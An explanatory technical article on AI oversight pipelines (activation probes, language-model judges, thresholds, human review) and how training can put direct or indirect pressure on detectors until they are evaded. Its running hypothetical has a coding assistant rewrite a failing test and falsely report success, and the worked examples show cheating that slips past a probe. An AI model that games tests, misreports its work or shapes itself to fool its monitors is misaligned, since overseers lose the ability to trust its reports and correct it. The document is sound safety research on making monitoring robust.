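# Differentiable and Discrete Components in AI Oversight, and How Easily Each Is Exploited

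## Detectors, gradients and the two kinds of pressure on them

An oversight pipeline is the chain of detectors, thresholds and reviewers that checks what an AI system does. A detector is any component that scores a model's text, or the numbers the model computes internally, for unwanted behaviour. A monitor is a detector that runs on a model in training or in use. Large developers now arrange these components in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Google runs probes in the public versions of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) details the work those probes draw on.

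Some oversight components are smooth mathematical functions, so an optimiser can calculate which small change would lower the score. It can't do this for a keyword list or a human reviewer. This difference doesn't by itself make the smooth components weaker, but a designer who believes it does will build a different pipeline from one who doesn't.

### One answer, five checks

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to fix a program that fails its test. The assistant instead rewrites the test so that it always passes, and reports that the program works. A hypothetical pipeline of five components checks the answer.

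The first is a linear probe. While a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers are its activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from them, here "the model is cheating on its task". For an answer of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ at some chosen layer, the simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues consider takes a weighted sum at each token and averages:

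$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Suppose it outputs 0.81 for the rewritten test.

Next, a second language model, the judge, reads the answer as text. The pipeline appends the answer to a prompt someone has written to describe the unwanted behaviour, runs the judge and parses its reply. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), which covers this kind of cheating, the judge outputs a number from 0 to 10. In our example, it outputs 7.

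The keyword rule treats the same text as a string of characters and outputs 1 if the string contains an entry on a list, such as the name of the test function, and 0 otherwise. It outputs 1 for this answer, and would also output 1 for an honest answer that mentioned the function.

The hard threshold takes a score as input, rather than the answer itself, and outputs 1 if the score exceeds a fixed value $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Wong and colleagues convert both their probe's score and their judge's score to a yes or no this way, setting each threshold so that 5% of acceptable validation examples would exceed it.

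Finally, a human reviewer reads the flagged transcript and decides whether to dismiss the case, block the answer or investigate further. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported such an arrangement, in which a language model checks the tool use and reasoning of OpenAI's internal coding agents after each session and people review the suspicious cases.

Real pipelines rarely run every component on every answer. Kramár and colleagues screen users' prompts for attempts at cyberattack by setting two thresholds on a probe's score. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends only the rest to a language model. It called the language model on fewer than 10% of prompts and missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone, though the error bars are wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++*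 (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's version, in which a linear probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses a probe and a separate classifier together to make the decision.

### Gradients and backpropagation

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that can change. Each slope is the rate at which the output rises or falls as that quantity changes slightly. With only one quantity, the gradient is the ordinary derivative.

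Take a toy model with one adjustable parameter, $\theta$. On some fixed text it computes one activation, $h = 3\theta$. A probe turns that into $s = 2h - 4$ and outputs $p = \sigma(s)$. At $\theta = 1$ the activation is 3, $s$ is 2 and the probe's score is 0.88. To find how the score depends on $\theta$, work backwards from the output and multiply the slopes of the steps:

- from $s$ to $p$ the slope is $p(1-p)$, about 0.105;
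- from $h$ to $s$ it is 2;
- from $\theta$ to $h$ it is 3.

The product is about 0.63. Lowering $\theta$ by 0.01 should therefore lower the score by about 0.006, and it does. Backpropagation applies the same procedure to a full network. It starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, reusing the slopes it has already computed, so a single backward pass gives the slope for every parameter. Finding the slopes by nudging parameters one at a time would take a separate run for each, and large models have billions of parameters.

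Adding a hard threshold at 0.5 makes the pipeline output 1 whenever $\theta$ is above two thirds and 0 whenever it is below. At $\theta = 1$, a small change in $\theta$ doesn't change the output, so the last slope in the chain is zero, and so is the whole product. At the jump, the slope is undefined. *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (2023) uses this step function to illustrate why branching programs are a problem for automatic differentiation, and one remedy it discusses is to differentiate a smooth approximation of the step. In the toy case, a smooth substitute is already available, because the threshold is applied to the smooth score $p$. Anyone with access to $p$ can use it directly and ignore the threshold.

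### Which components pass a gradient

| Component | Kind | Where a gradient stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | Differentiable | Nowhere between the activations and the score |
| Language-model judge | Differentiable in parts | At the words it reads, and again where a program parses its reply |
| Keyword rule | Discrete | At the comparison with the list |
| Hard threshold | Discrete | At the cut-off |
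| Human reviewer | Discrete | Everywhere; nobody can write the function down |

Most rows are easy to classify. *Sample-Smooth Spaces* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of programming languages, treats comparison results, branch choices and labels as values that a program must not differentiate. Some probes look less clear-cut. One design from Kramár and colleagues replaces the average over tokens with a maximum. For optimisation, it belongs with the linear probe, because a maximum has a slope almost everywhere (through whichever token currently scores highest) despite its kinks.

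The judge is hard to classify as either differentiable or discrete. It is an ordinary neural network, as smooth as the model it monitors, and backpropagation works from the vectors that represent its input words through to its output probabilities. Gradients break at both ends, where the judge reads and writes discrete words. The break at the output can be avoided. One baseline in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, skips the written reply and uses the probability that the model assigns to the input being harmful, which is a smooth score. The break at the input is harder to remove, because the judge receives words drawn at random from the monitored model's next-word probabilities. A slight change in those probabilities usually leaves the word the same, but occasionally produces a quite different one.

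Sampling also limits what a gradient through the probe can reach. With the text held fixed, the path from the model's parameters through the activations to the probe's score is differentiable. But the model generates the text through a series of random draws, and the gradient doesn't pass through those. "Differentiable" therefore describes a path between two quantities, and the same detector can be differentiable with respect to the parameters but not the words.

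### Searching for inputs and training the model

An optimiser can work against a detector in two situations. In the first, the model and the detector both stay fixed while someone searches for text that the detector misses. An outside user normally sees only an answer or a refusal, and cannot compute the gradient of even a smooth probe, because that requires the model's weights. For such a user, whether the detector is differentiable may matter less than how many tries the system allows. The layering of detectors also matters, because a prompt that gets past a weak first stage never reaches the stronger second one, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out. They had not tested their detectors against people attacking them directly.

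In the other situation, the developer trains the watched model with the detector's score as part of the training objective. Training changes the model's parameters, which affects every later answer. The developer has the weights, so they can choose whether to use the gradient.

The *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. The *reward* is a number that scores a finished answer. *Reinforcement learning* samples many answers from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Preference training* uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation, does not need the separately trained reward model that reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on,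 as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

The *KL penalty* discourages the policy from moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that only maximises a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Implementations often estimate the penalty for each token as $\beta(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to the token, and $\beta$ sets the strength. If the reference gave a token probability 0.1, the policy gives it 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.07. The penalty applies to changes in output probabilities, but not to changes in activations that leave those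 probabilities the same.

That matters because training can improve a detector's score by two routes. Direct pressure is the part of a training update that changes the score on a fixed text by changing the activations the detector reads. Indirect pressure is the part that makes texts with good scores more likely. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, happen to use both in one small study. In the first experiment they train a model to imitate a fixed set of toxic comments and add the probe's toxicity score to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

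$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(h)$$

In the first experiment, the probe stays frozen, and gradients run back through it into the language model. The texts are fixed in advance, so the extra loss term can fall only if the activations $h$ change, which makes the pressure purely direct. In the second experiment, the original model writes five answers to each prompt, and the answers the probe scores as least and most toxic become a preference pair. Training uses only this pair, so no gradient passes through the probe and the pressure is indirect.

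Reinforcement learning can also use probes that don't read the activations of the model being trained. In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), probes grade a model's attempts to retract or correct its own false statements, and the grades serve as reward. The probes read the activations of the base model, a frozen copy from before training. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to train a model that writes practice tasks, and explains that the policy cannot raise its reward by shifting the activations the probe reads. The policy can still raise its reward by writing different text.

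### Counting a detector's mistakes

Take nine answers with invented scores and a threshold of 0.5.

| Score | The answer was in fact | Result at threshold 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.92 | unwanted | caught |
| 0.81 | unwanted | caught |
| 0.70 | acceptable | false alarm |
| 0.64 | unwanted | caught |
| 0.42 | acceptable | passed |
| 0.35 | unwanted | missed |
| 0.30 | acceptable | passed |
| 0.22 | acceptable | passed |
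| 0.10 | acceptable | passed |

The true positive rate is the share of unwanted answers that the detector flags, here three of four, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that it flags, here one of five, or 20%. Raising the threshold can lower the false positive rate, but it can also lower the true positive rate. At 0.75, the detector flags no acceptable answers but only two of the four unwanted ones. At 0.33, it flags all four unwanted answers and two acceptable ones.

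AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the ranking without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unwanted answer scores above a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table has 20 such pairs (4 × 5), and the unwanted answer scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85.

A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless in a busy service, which needs a very low false positive rate. Across a million acceptable answers, a rate of 5% means 50,000 false alarms and a rate of 0.05% means 500. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues regard ordinary AUROC as unreliable at such low rates, and use a version that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. Others fix the false positive rate and compare how much each detector catches. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time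 Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) allowed each detector to flag at most 5% of a set of challenging benign conversations. Their probe then caught 93.1% of harmful passages in test conversations, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. The probe had the advantage of training on more than a million labelled passages, so the gap is weak evidence that monitoring activations generally works better than monitoring text.

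The table also illustrates two ways a detector can fail under pressure. In *evasion*, unwanted behaviour comes to score below the existing threshold. If training halves every score in the table, for example, the highest becomes 0.46 and the detector catches nothing at the old threshold. But the ranking is unchanged, so AUROC is still 0.85 and moving the threshold to 0.25 restores the old performance exactly. In *degradation*, training mixes up the ranking until AUROC is near 0.5, and no threshold helps. An auditor who checks only the number of alarms can't distinguish either failure from a model that has stopped misbehaving.

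Removing the gradient protects a detector from these failures only if unwanted behaviour keeps setting off the alarm however long the optimiser runs. The one-parameter model gives some reason to suspect that it only slows the optimiser down, so that the optimiser reaches the same result after more attempts. At $\theta = 1$ the hard threshold gave the optimiser a slope of zero, which didn't indicate which way to move, but anyone who tried $\theta = 0.6$ would have found the alarm silent.

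## Tracing how training reaches a detector

Trying $\theta = 0.6$ silenced the alarm because the alarm depended on $\theta$, and this did not require computing a slope. A language model's parameters can affect a detector by two routes, through the probability of each text and through the activations. Training methods differ in which routes they use, and a short calculation separates the two routes.

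### Two terms in one gradient

Leave the prompt out of the notation. A policy with parameters $\theta$ writes the text $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$ and earns a task reward $r(y)$, for instance 1 if the tests pass. A detector then scores the text. Its score $D$ may depend on the words themselves and on the activations $h_\theta(y)$ that the model computes while processing them. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the total reward for one text is

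$$R_\theta(y) = r(y) - \lambda\, D\big(y, h_\theta(y)\big),$$

and the developer wants to maximise its average over the texts the model writes:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R_\theta(y).$$

Both factors contain $\theta$, so the product rule gives two sums:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R_\theta(y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y) + \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, \nabla R_\theta(y).$$

These sums run over every possible text, far too many to list. The one containing $\nabla R_\theta$ is already an average over the model's own texts, so a developer can estimate it by sampling. The other becomes an average too after the substitution $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, which is the derivative of a logarithm rearranged. The result is

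$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{through the probabilities}} \;-\; \underbrace{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta D\big(y, h_\theta(y)\big)\big]}_{\text{through the activations}}.$$

In the activation term, $y$ is fixed while $\theta$ varies. The task reward $r(y)$ depends only on the text, so it contributes nothing to this term.

The vector $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more likely. The probability term multiplies this direction by the reward, so training makes texts with higher reward more likely and others less likely. The detector's contribution to this term, $-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[D\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta]$, is the indirect pressure. Computing it requires only a numerical score from the detector, so the score can come from a keyword match or a human verdict as well as from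 a probe.

The activation term is the direct pressure. By the chain rule, it is the slope of $D$ with respect to the activations times the slope of the activations with respect to $\theta$, so it is zero if either slope is zero. A hard threshold makes the first slope zero almost everywhere, and the second is zero when the activations come from a model that training doesn't change.

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced the estimator behind the probability term under the name REINFORCE, and proved that its average update never points against the gradient of expected reward. The proof assumes that once the network's output is fixed, the weights have no influence on the reward. This holds in a game, where the rules determine the score. Textbooks such as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning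 for Robotics* (2026) still assume that the reward does not depend directly on $\theta$. The assumption fails when a probe reads the model being trained, because changing a weight changes the activations and so changes the reward for the same text. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2011) corrects for this by adding the gradient of the reward with respect to the parameters.

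*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule for estimating gradients through any mixture of random and deterministic steps. In its graphs, an arrow runs from each quantity to every quantity it affects. One route from $\theta$ to the detector's score goes through the sampled text, and another goes through the activations. If a route includes a random draw, the draw's probabilities must vary smoothly with $\theta$, but the steps after the draw may be discontinuous. A route without a random draw must be differentiable at every step. Training therefore can't reach a discrete detector through the activations, but it can still reach it through the sampled text. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) derives the same two gradient terms, one for each route, for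 a penalty on a probe's score.

Some generators have a third route, through the sample itself. Williams considered an output of the form $y = \mu + \sigma z$, where $z$ is random noise. With $z$ held fixed, $y$ changes smoothly with $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so a gradient can pass through the sample. Diffusion image generators add Gaussian noise in this way. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, a 2024 tutorial by Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, therefore lists direct backpropagation of the reward as a separate method from ordinary reinforcement learning. Language models produce discrete words, which can't be written as a mean plus noise, so without approximations they have only the two routes in the formula.

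### Five ways to train against one probe

Take a single linear probe with fixed weights. It is differentiable in each of the following setups, yet the pressure on it varies.

#### Backpropagation through a probe on the live model

Here the probe reads the activations of the model in training, and the developer lets the gradient run back through its score. Both terms act. Schulman and colleagues show how to get them from standard software, by differentiating one expression per sampled text:

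$$\hat{R}\,\log \pi_\theta(y) \;-\; \lambda\, D\big(y, h_\theta(y)\big).$$

The hat marks a number that the software treats as a constant. Differentiating the logarithm produces the probability term, and differentiating $D$ produces the activation term. When the texts are fixed, as in Wehner and Fritz's first experiment, only the direct pressure remains.

#### Ordinary policy-gradient training

Detaching the probe's score removes the second part of that expression. The probe still reads the live model and its score still enters the reward, but only inside $\hat{R}$, as a constant. The update keeps the indirect pressure and drops the direct pressure. It is no longer the gradient of $J$, because it ignores the reward's dependence on the activations.

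These two setups can differ by a single line of code. A description such as "the reward includes a probe penalty" fits both, so an auditor has to find out whether gradients flow through the score.

Detaching the score doesn't stop the activations from changing. Fel and colleagues note that under their own formula, the parameters change at every update and the activations change with them. This drift occurs even when training involves no probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a model during GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt, with a reward for coding. The performance of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. About half of the loss therefore came from the old probe no longer matching the newer activations,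 and refitting could recover it. Nothing in that training rewarded a change in the probe's reading. A detector can lose accuracy without either kind of pressure on it, so a decline during training is not by itself evidence that the model was optimised against the detector.

#### A probe on a frozen copy

The developer can also run the finished text through a frozen copy of the model and apply the probe there. *Drop the Act* (2026) does this to train models to stop writing reasoning steps that are only for show. The policy writes its reasoning, the frozen copy processes the same text, and the probe scores each step from the copy's activations. This takes an extra pass through the frozen copy, but no extra generation.

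The score is now $D(y, h_{\theta_0}(y))$, where $\theta_0$ is fixed. The activations don't depend on $\theta$, so the direct term is exactly zero. Williams's assumption therefore holds again, and treating the score as a constant no longer leaves anything out.

For the optimiser, a probe on a frozen copy is therefore a function of text, just like a language-model judge or a keyword list. It may score text more or less accurately than they do, but training affects its score in the same way, by changing the text the model writes. This is enough for a model to find what a fixed probe overrates. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, where the reward came from a probe on a frozen copy, the model that wrote practice tasks drifted towards a single topic.

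A pipeline that trains with the frozen copy may still use the probe to monitor the live model after release. The live activations will have drifted by then, and the zero in the formula doesn't show how well the probe works on them.

#### Preference pairs labelled by a probe

Here, as in Wehner and Fritz's second experiment, the probe's only job is to pick out a better answer, $y^+$, and a worse one, $y^-$. Direct preference optimisation then changes the parameters in the direction

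$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^-),$$

multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the model comes to prefer $y^+$ clearly enough. Only the order of the two answers survives from the detector's scores, so replacing the probe with a human who ranked the answers identically would give the same update.

The labels carry the detector's mistakes into training. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) examines how one lie detector scored different responses to a single question. The score depended heavily on whether the response was true, but also to some extent on features that merely tend to accompany lies. When such a feature decides which response in a pair ranks higher, the model learns that feature from the pair. If the developer collects all the responses in advance, though, training can favour a well-scored lie only if the collection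 already contains one or the model generalises to it from similar responses.

#### Evolution strategies

The last method computes no gradient through the model. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, added random noise to a network's parameters many times over, ran each altered network, recorded its reward, and moved the original parameters towards the alterations that had done well:

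$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon_i)\, \varepsilon_i .$$

Each $\varepsilon_i$ is a list of random numbers, one per parameter; $\sigma$ sets the size of the alterations, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. For small $\sigma$, the reward of an altered model is about $J(\theta) + \sigma\, \varepsilon_i \cdot \nabla J$. Multiplying this by $\varepsilon_i/\sigma$ and averaging over many draws cancels the constant term and leaves $\nabla J$.

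This includes both terms of $\nabla J$. If the probe reads the live model, each altered model has slightly different activations and so receives a slightly different score for the same text. Alterations that lower the score receive more reward, and the update moves the parameters toward them. The direct pressure is therefore present even though nobody has differentiated the probe. As before, running the probe on a frozen copy of the model removes this pressure.

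Making the detector discrete doesn't reliably stop training from reaching it. In the one-parameter model, the alarm sounds above $\theta = 2/3$ and the current value is $\theta = 1$, where backpropagation gave a slope of zero. If noise of size $\sigma = 0.5$ is added to $\theta$, about a quarter of the altered models fall below the cut-off and silence the alarm. The average alarm rate over the altered models has a slope of about 0.64, which evolution strategies follow. Salimans and colleagues describe the effect as a Gaussian blur of the original objective. The noise must be large enough to reach the cut-off. With $\sigma = 0.1$, only about 4 altered models in 10,000 do, and the rest all receive the same verdict, so they give the method nothing to compare.

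Until recently, most researchers expected evolution strategies to fail on networks with billions of parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned every parameter of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using just 30 altered copies of the model per step. On an arithmetic puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 60.5% accuracy, against 32.5% for the best reinforcement-learning run. The altered copies always chose their most probable next word, so every difference in reward came from the parameters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used the method for an objective that ordinary backpropagation could not handle, in which a model's answers to two separate questions are compared.

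It is harder to say how strong the direct pressure would be in practice. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can improve steadily even when all 30 altered versions do worse than it does, because the differences among them still indicate a good direction. In the paper's simplified analysis, each update has a component of fixed expected size along the gradient, plus random movement in every other direction that is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{(d-1)/N}$, for $d$ parameters and $N$ altered models. With 7 billion parameters and 30 altered models, that factor is about 15,000. The gradient component can accumulate because only it points the same way at each step, but a probe on such a model would also face a lot of random drift. Qiu and colleagues report less exploitation of the reward than with reinforcement learning, and attribute this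 to the method optimising a distribution of nearby models instead of a single one. They rewarded puzzle answers and concise replies, neither of which depends on activations, so their result is weak reassurance about a live probe.

#### What the optimiser follows

| Setup | Indirect pressure | Direct pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backpropagation through a live probe | Yes, if the model writes the texts | Yes |
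| Policy gradient, live probe, score held constant | Yes | No, though activations drift |
| Probe on a frozen copy | Yes | Exactly zero |
| Preference pairs labelled by a probe | Yes, through the chosen pairs | No |
| Evolution strategies, live probe | Yes | Yes, without computing a gradient |

Training puts direct pressure on the same differentiable probe in two of these setups but not in three others. Evolution strategies would still put direct pressure on a thresholded version of the probe, which is discrete. Someone auditing a training run therefore learns more by first asking whose activations the detector reads, and whether the optimiser responds to changes in them, than by asking whether the detector is differentiable. Differentiability matters after that, because it lets the optimiser follow the activation route with little compute. The text route is open in every setup in the table.

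### A model with two answers

An invented example shows how the two pressures interact. The coding assistant from earlier can give two answers, each with probability 0.5. The honest answer is a partial fix that earns 0.6. The cheating answer rewrites the test, which earns a task reward of 1, minus the probe's score of 0.9, for a total of 0.1.

Write the probability of cheating as $p = \sigma(z)$ and the probe's score for the cheating answer as $q = \sigma(s)$, where $\sigma$ is once more the function from the probe's formula. The inputs $z$ and $s$ are called logits. Expected reward is

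$$J = (1-p)\times 0.6 + p\,(1-q).$$

The gradient through the probabilities is the slope with respect to the cheating logit $z$:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = p(1-p)\big[(1-q) - 0.6\big] = 0.25 \times (0.1 - 0.6) = -0.125.$$

The task reward alone would push this logit up by 0.1, because cheating earns more than honesty when there is no detector. The penalty pushes it down by 0.225, so the model cheats less overall, as the developer wants.

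The direct gradient is the slope with respect to the probe's logit $s$:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s} = -p\,q(1-q) = -0.5 \times 0.09 = -0.045.$$

It is also negative, but following it doesn't change the behaviour and makes the probe less likely to flag the same cheating answer. A KL penalty wouldn't counteract this change.

The indirect gradient initially favours honesty and is nearly three times as large. But cheating becomes the better-rewarded option again once the probe's score falls below 0.4, because its reward then exceeds 0.6. Suppose gradient ascent can adjust $z$ and $s$ independently, with a step size of 1. Over roughly the first 300 steps, the probability of cheating falls from 50% to about 2%, and the score falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Someone who stopped there and looked only at behaviour would think training had succeeded. The indirect gradient then changes sign and starts to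 promote cheating. Fewer than 400 steps later, the model is back to cheating half the time, with a probe score of about 0.06.

If the score stays at 0.9 throughout, as it would on a frozen copy, cheating is below 1% by step 300 and keeps falling.

The toy favors the direct route because it includes a logit that changes only the probe's reading. In a real network, the model may also need the features that the probe reads for its task, so changing them could hurt its performance. The weights that make cheating likely may also overlap with those that make it detectable. The step counts therefore mean little for real training. The reversal at 0.4 follows from the rewards, not the step counts, and happens whenever anything, including undirected drift, lowers the score that far while the model still cheats occasionally.

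#### A rare answer that the probe misses

Removing the direct route doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Suppose the score of the obvious cheat stays at 0.9 and there is a third answer, a different way of cheating that the probe scores at only 0.2. This answer earns 0.8, more than any other. The model gives it with probability 0.001 and splits the remaining probability equally between the other two.

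Nothing in the activations has to change for this answer to succeed, because the probe already misjudges it. The optimiser only has to come across it. In 1,000 samples, the chance of that is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

When the rare answer does turn up, policy-gradient training compares its reward of 0.8 with the current average of about 0.35 and raises its probability. With a separate logit for each answer and a step size of 1, a single sample roughly doubles that probability, to 0.002, which makes the answer more likely to turn up again. Later, when the obvious cheat has almost disappeared and the average reward has risen to nearly 0.6, the rare answer still earns 0.2 more than the honest answer, so with no other constraint, training ends up favouring it.

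Every number here enters the update as a constant, so the calculation would be the same if a probe on a frozen copy, a language-model judge or a human reviewer gave the same scores. A hard rule that flagged the obvious cheat and missed the rare one would also produce the same outcome. Byrnes similarly argues in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) that a policy gradient reinforces an undetected deceptive plan that occurs by chance, even where no gradient would have created it. He adds that the system may also move towards such a plan gradually, through partial versions that earn some reward.

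The main remaining protection is the missed answer's low starting probability. If the model gave it one time in a million instead of one in a thousand, the same 1,000 samples would have only a 0.1% chance of containing it.

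## What a discrete component costs an optimiser

An optimiser's chance of finding a rare answer depends on how many samples it can draw. A missing gradient matters for the same reason. It leaves every answer reachable but can increase the number of evaluations the optimiser needs, sometimes by a factor of thousands and sometimes hardly at all.

### Estimating a slope from scores

A detector might read 4,096 numbers, a common size for the activations at one layer of a mid-sized language model. If the detector is differentiable, one backward pass gives the slope of its score with respect to each of them. According to *An Accelerated Directional Derivative Method for Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2018), that pass adds at most about five times the computation needed to calculate the score once, though the computer has to hold every intermediate result in memory.

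Without a gradient, the simplest substitute is finite differences. The developer computes the score, adds a small amount $h$ to one of the numbers, computes the score again and divides the change in score by $h$. Doing this for every number takes 4,097 evaluations, nearly 700 times the computation needed to get the score and its gradient together. On a curved function the slopes change after every step, so the developer has to repeat the evaluations each time.

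A hard threshold makes even this useless unless the score is already very close to the cut-off. Otherwise, all 4,096 nudges leave the verdict unchanged, and the developer gets only a list of zeros.

For a score that does change gradually, there is a cheaper estimate that uses random directions. The developer draws a vector $z$ of 4,096 random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and compares the score $F$ at two points:

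$$\hat g = \frac{F(x+uz)-F(x)}{u}\,z.$$

For small $u$ the fraction is close to $z\cdot\nabla F$, the slope in direction $z$. Multiplying by $z$ and averaging over many draws gives the gradient, because the products of different components of $z$ average to zero and the square of each component averages to one. Each estimate takes two evaluations instead of 4,097, but a single estimate is very poor. It always points along $z$ or directly against it, and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, with a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64. The estimate is also typically about 64 times too long. The optimiser therefore has to take very small steps, so that the errors cancel over many of them.

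Nesterov's *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011) proved that random gradient-free methods usually need at most $d$ times as many steps as ordinary gradient methods, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The proofs mostly concern convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys to get stuck in. A survey, *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019), notes that the 2017 version of the paper, written with Spokoiny, also has a guarantee for smooth non-convex functions, the relevant case for neural networks.

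Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, showed that the dependence on dimension is unavoidable in the worst case. After $k$ steps with two evaluations each, their method's error is at most about

$$R\,G\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}},$$

where $R$ is the size of the region being searched and $G$ bounds the size of the gradient. With full gradients the same bound holds without the $d$. To reach the same error, $k$ therefore has to be $d$ times larger, so a job of 1,000 steps becomes one of about 4 million. No other method that uses only pairs of values can do better on every such problem, apart from constant and sometimes logarithmic factors.

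The two evaluations in a pair share the same random example, so its peculiarities affect both values and largely cancel. Methods that get only one noisy value at a time have weaker guarantees. A language-model judge that samples its reply adds its own noise, so an optimiser gets the benefit of pairing only if it can also fix the judge's random draws.

These are worst-case results, and in practice an optimiser can need far fewer steps. Qiu and colleagues' runs with 30 altered copies per step would have been hopeless if the number of steps grew in proportion to a model's billions of parameters. Presumably they worked because the reward depended mostly on a small number of directions in parameter space.

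Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids most of the problem because it needs only one number per text from the detector. The optimiser has to sample more texts to make up for the missing gradient, but it doesn't have to perturb billions of parameters.

### Verdicts and scores

The number of texts depends partly on how much the detector reveals about each one. A pass/fail verdict carries one bit of information when both verdicts are equally likely, and less otherwise. A detector that flags 5% of answers reveals about 0.29 bits per query on average, and one that passes only one answer in a thousand reveals about 0.01. A judge's score from 0 to 10 can carry up to about 3.5 bits, and a probe's score to three decimal places up to about 10.

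Replacing a detector's score with a pass/fail verdict matters in practice mostly because it hides differences among the answers that fail. Suppose a detector scores two cheating answers at 0.92 and 0.64. A threshold of 0.5 flags both, so an optimiser given only the verdicts has no basis for preferring either. If it is given the scores, it can favour answers like the second, which is closer to passing, long before any of them passes.

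Suppose that training compares eight answers to the same prompt. If each has a 1% chance of passing the detector, all eight fail in 92% of groups ($0.99^8$), which leaves the optimiser nothing to compare. If each has a 50% chance, all eight get the same verdict in fewer than 1% of groups. Hiding the score therefore slows an optimiser a great deal when passing is rare, but only a little once the model passes about half the time.

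An optimiser can also recover a score from pass/fail verdicts by querying repeatedly. If a judge samples its reply, the same answer may pass once and fail the next time. Judging the answer a hundred times estimates its chance of passing to within about five percentage points (one standard error). A fixed rule always gives the same answer the same verdict, but the optimiser can still get a score by testing small variations of the answer, if some pass and others fail.

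### How averaging removes a jump

Evolution strategies smooth a jump by averaging over altered models. Averaging over a single model's answers, as training does, can also smooth it. Suppose the answers' scores are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and scores above 0.5 raise the alarm, so half the answers raise it. If an update lowers every score by 0.01, the share falls to 47.5%, and another 0.01 brings it to 45%. The alarm rate has a slope of 2.5, even though the slope for almost every individual answer is zero.

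Ordinary backpropagation misses this because it finds the slope for each answer separately, gets zero each time, and then averages the zeros. Policy gradients and evolution strategies can both recover the slope of 2.5.

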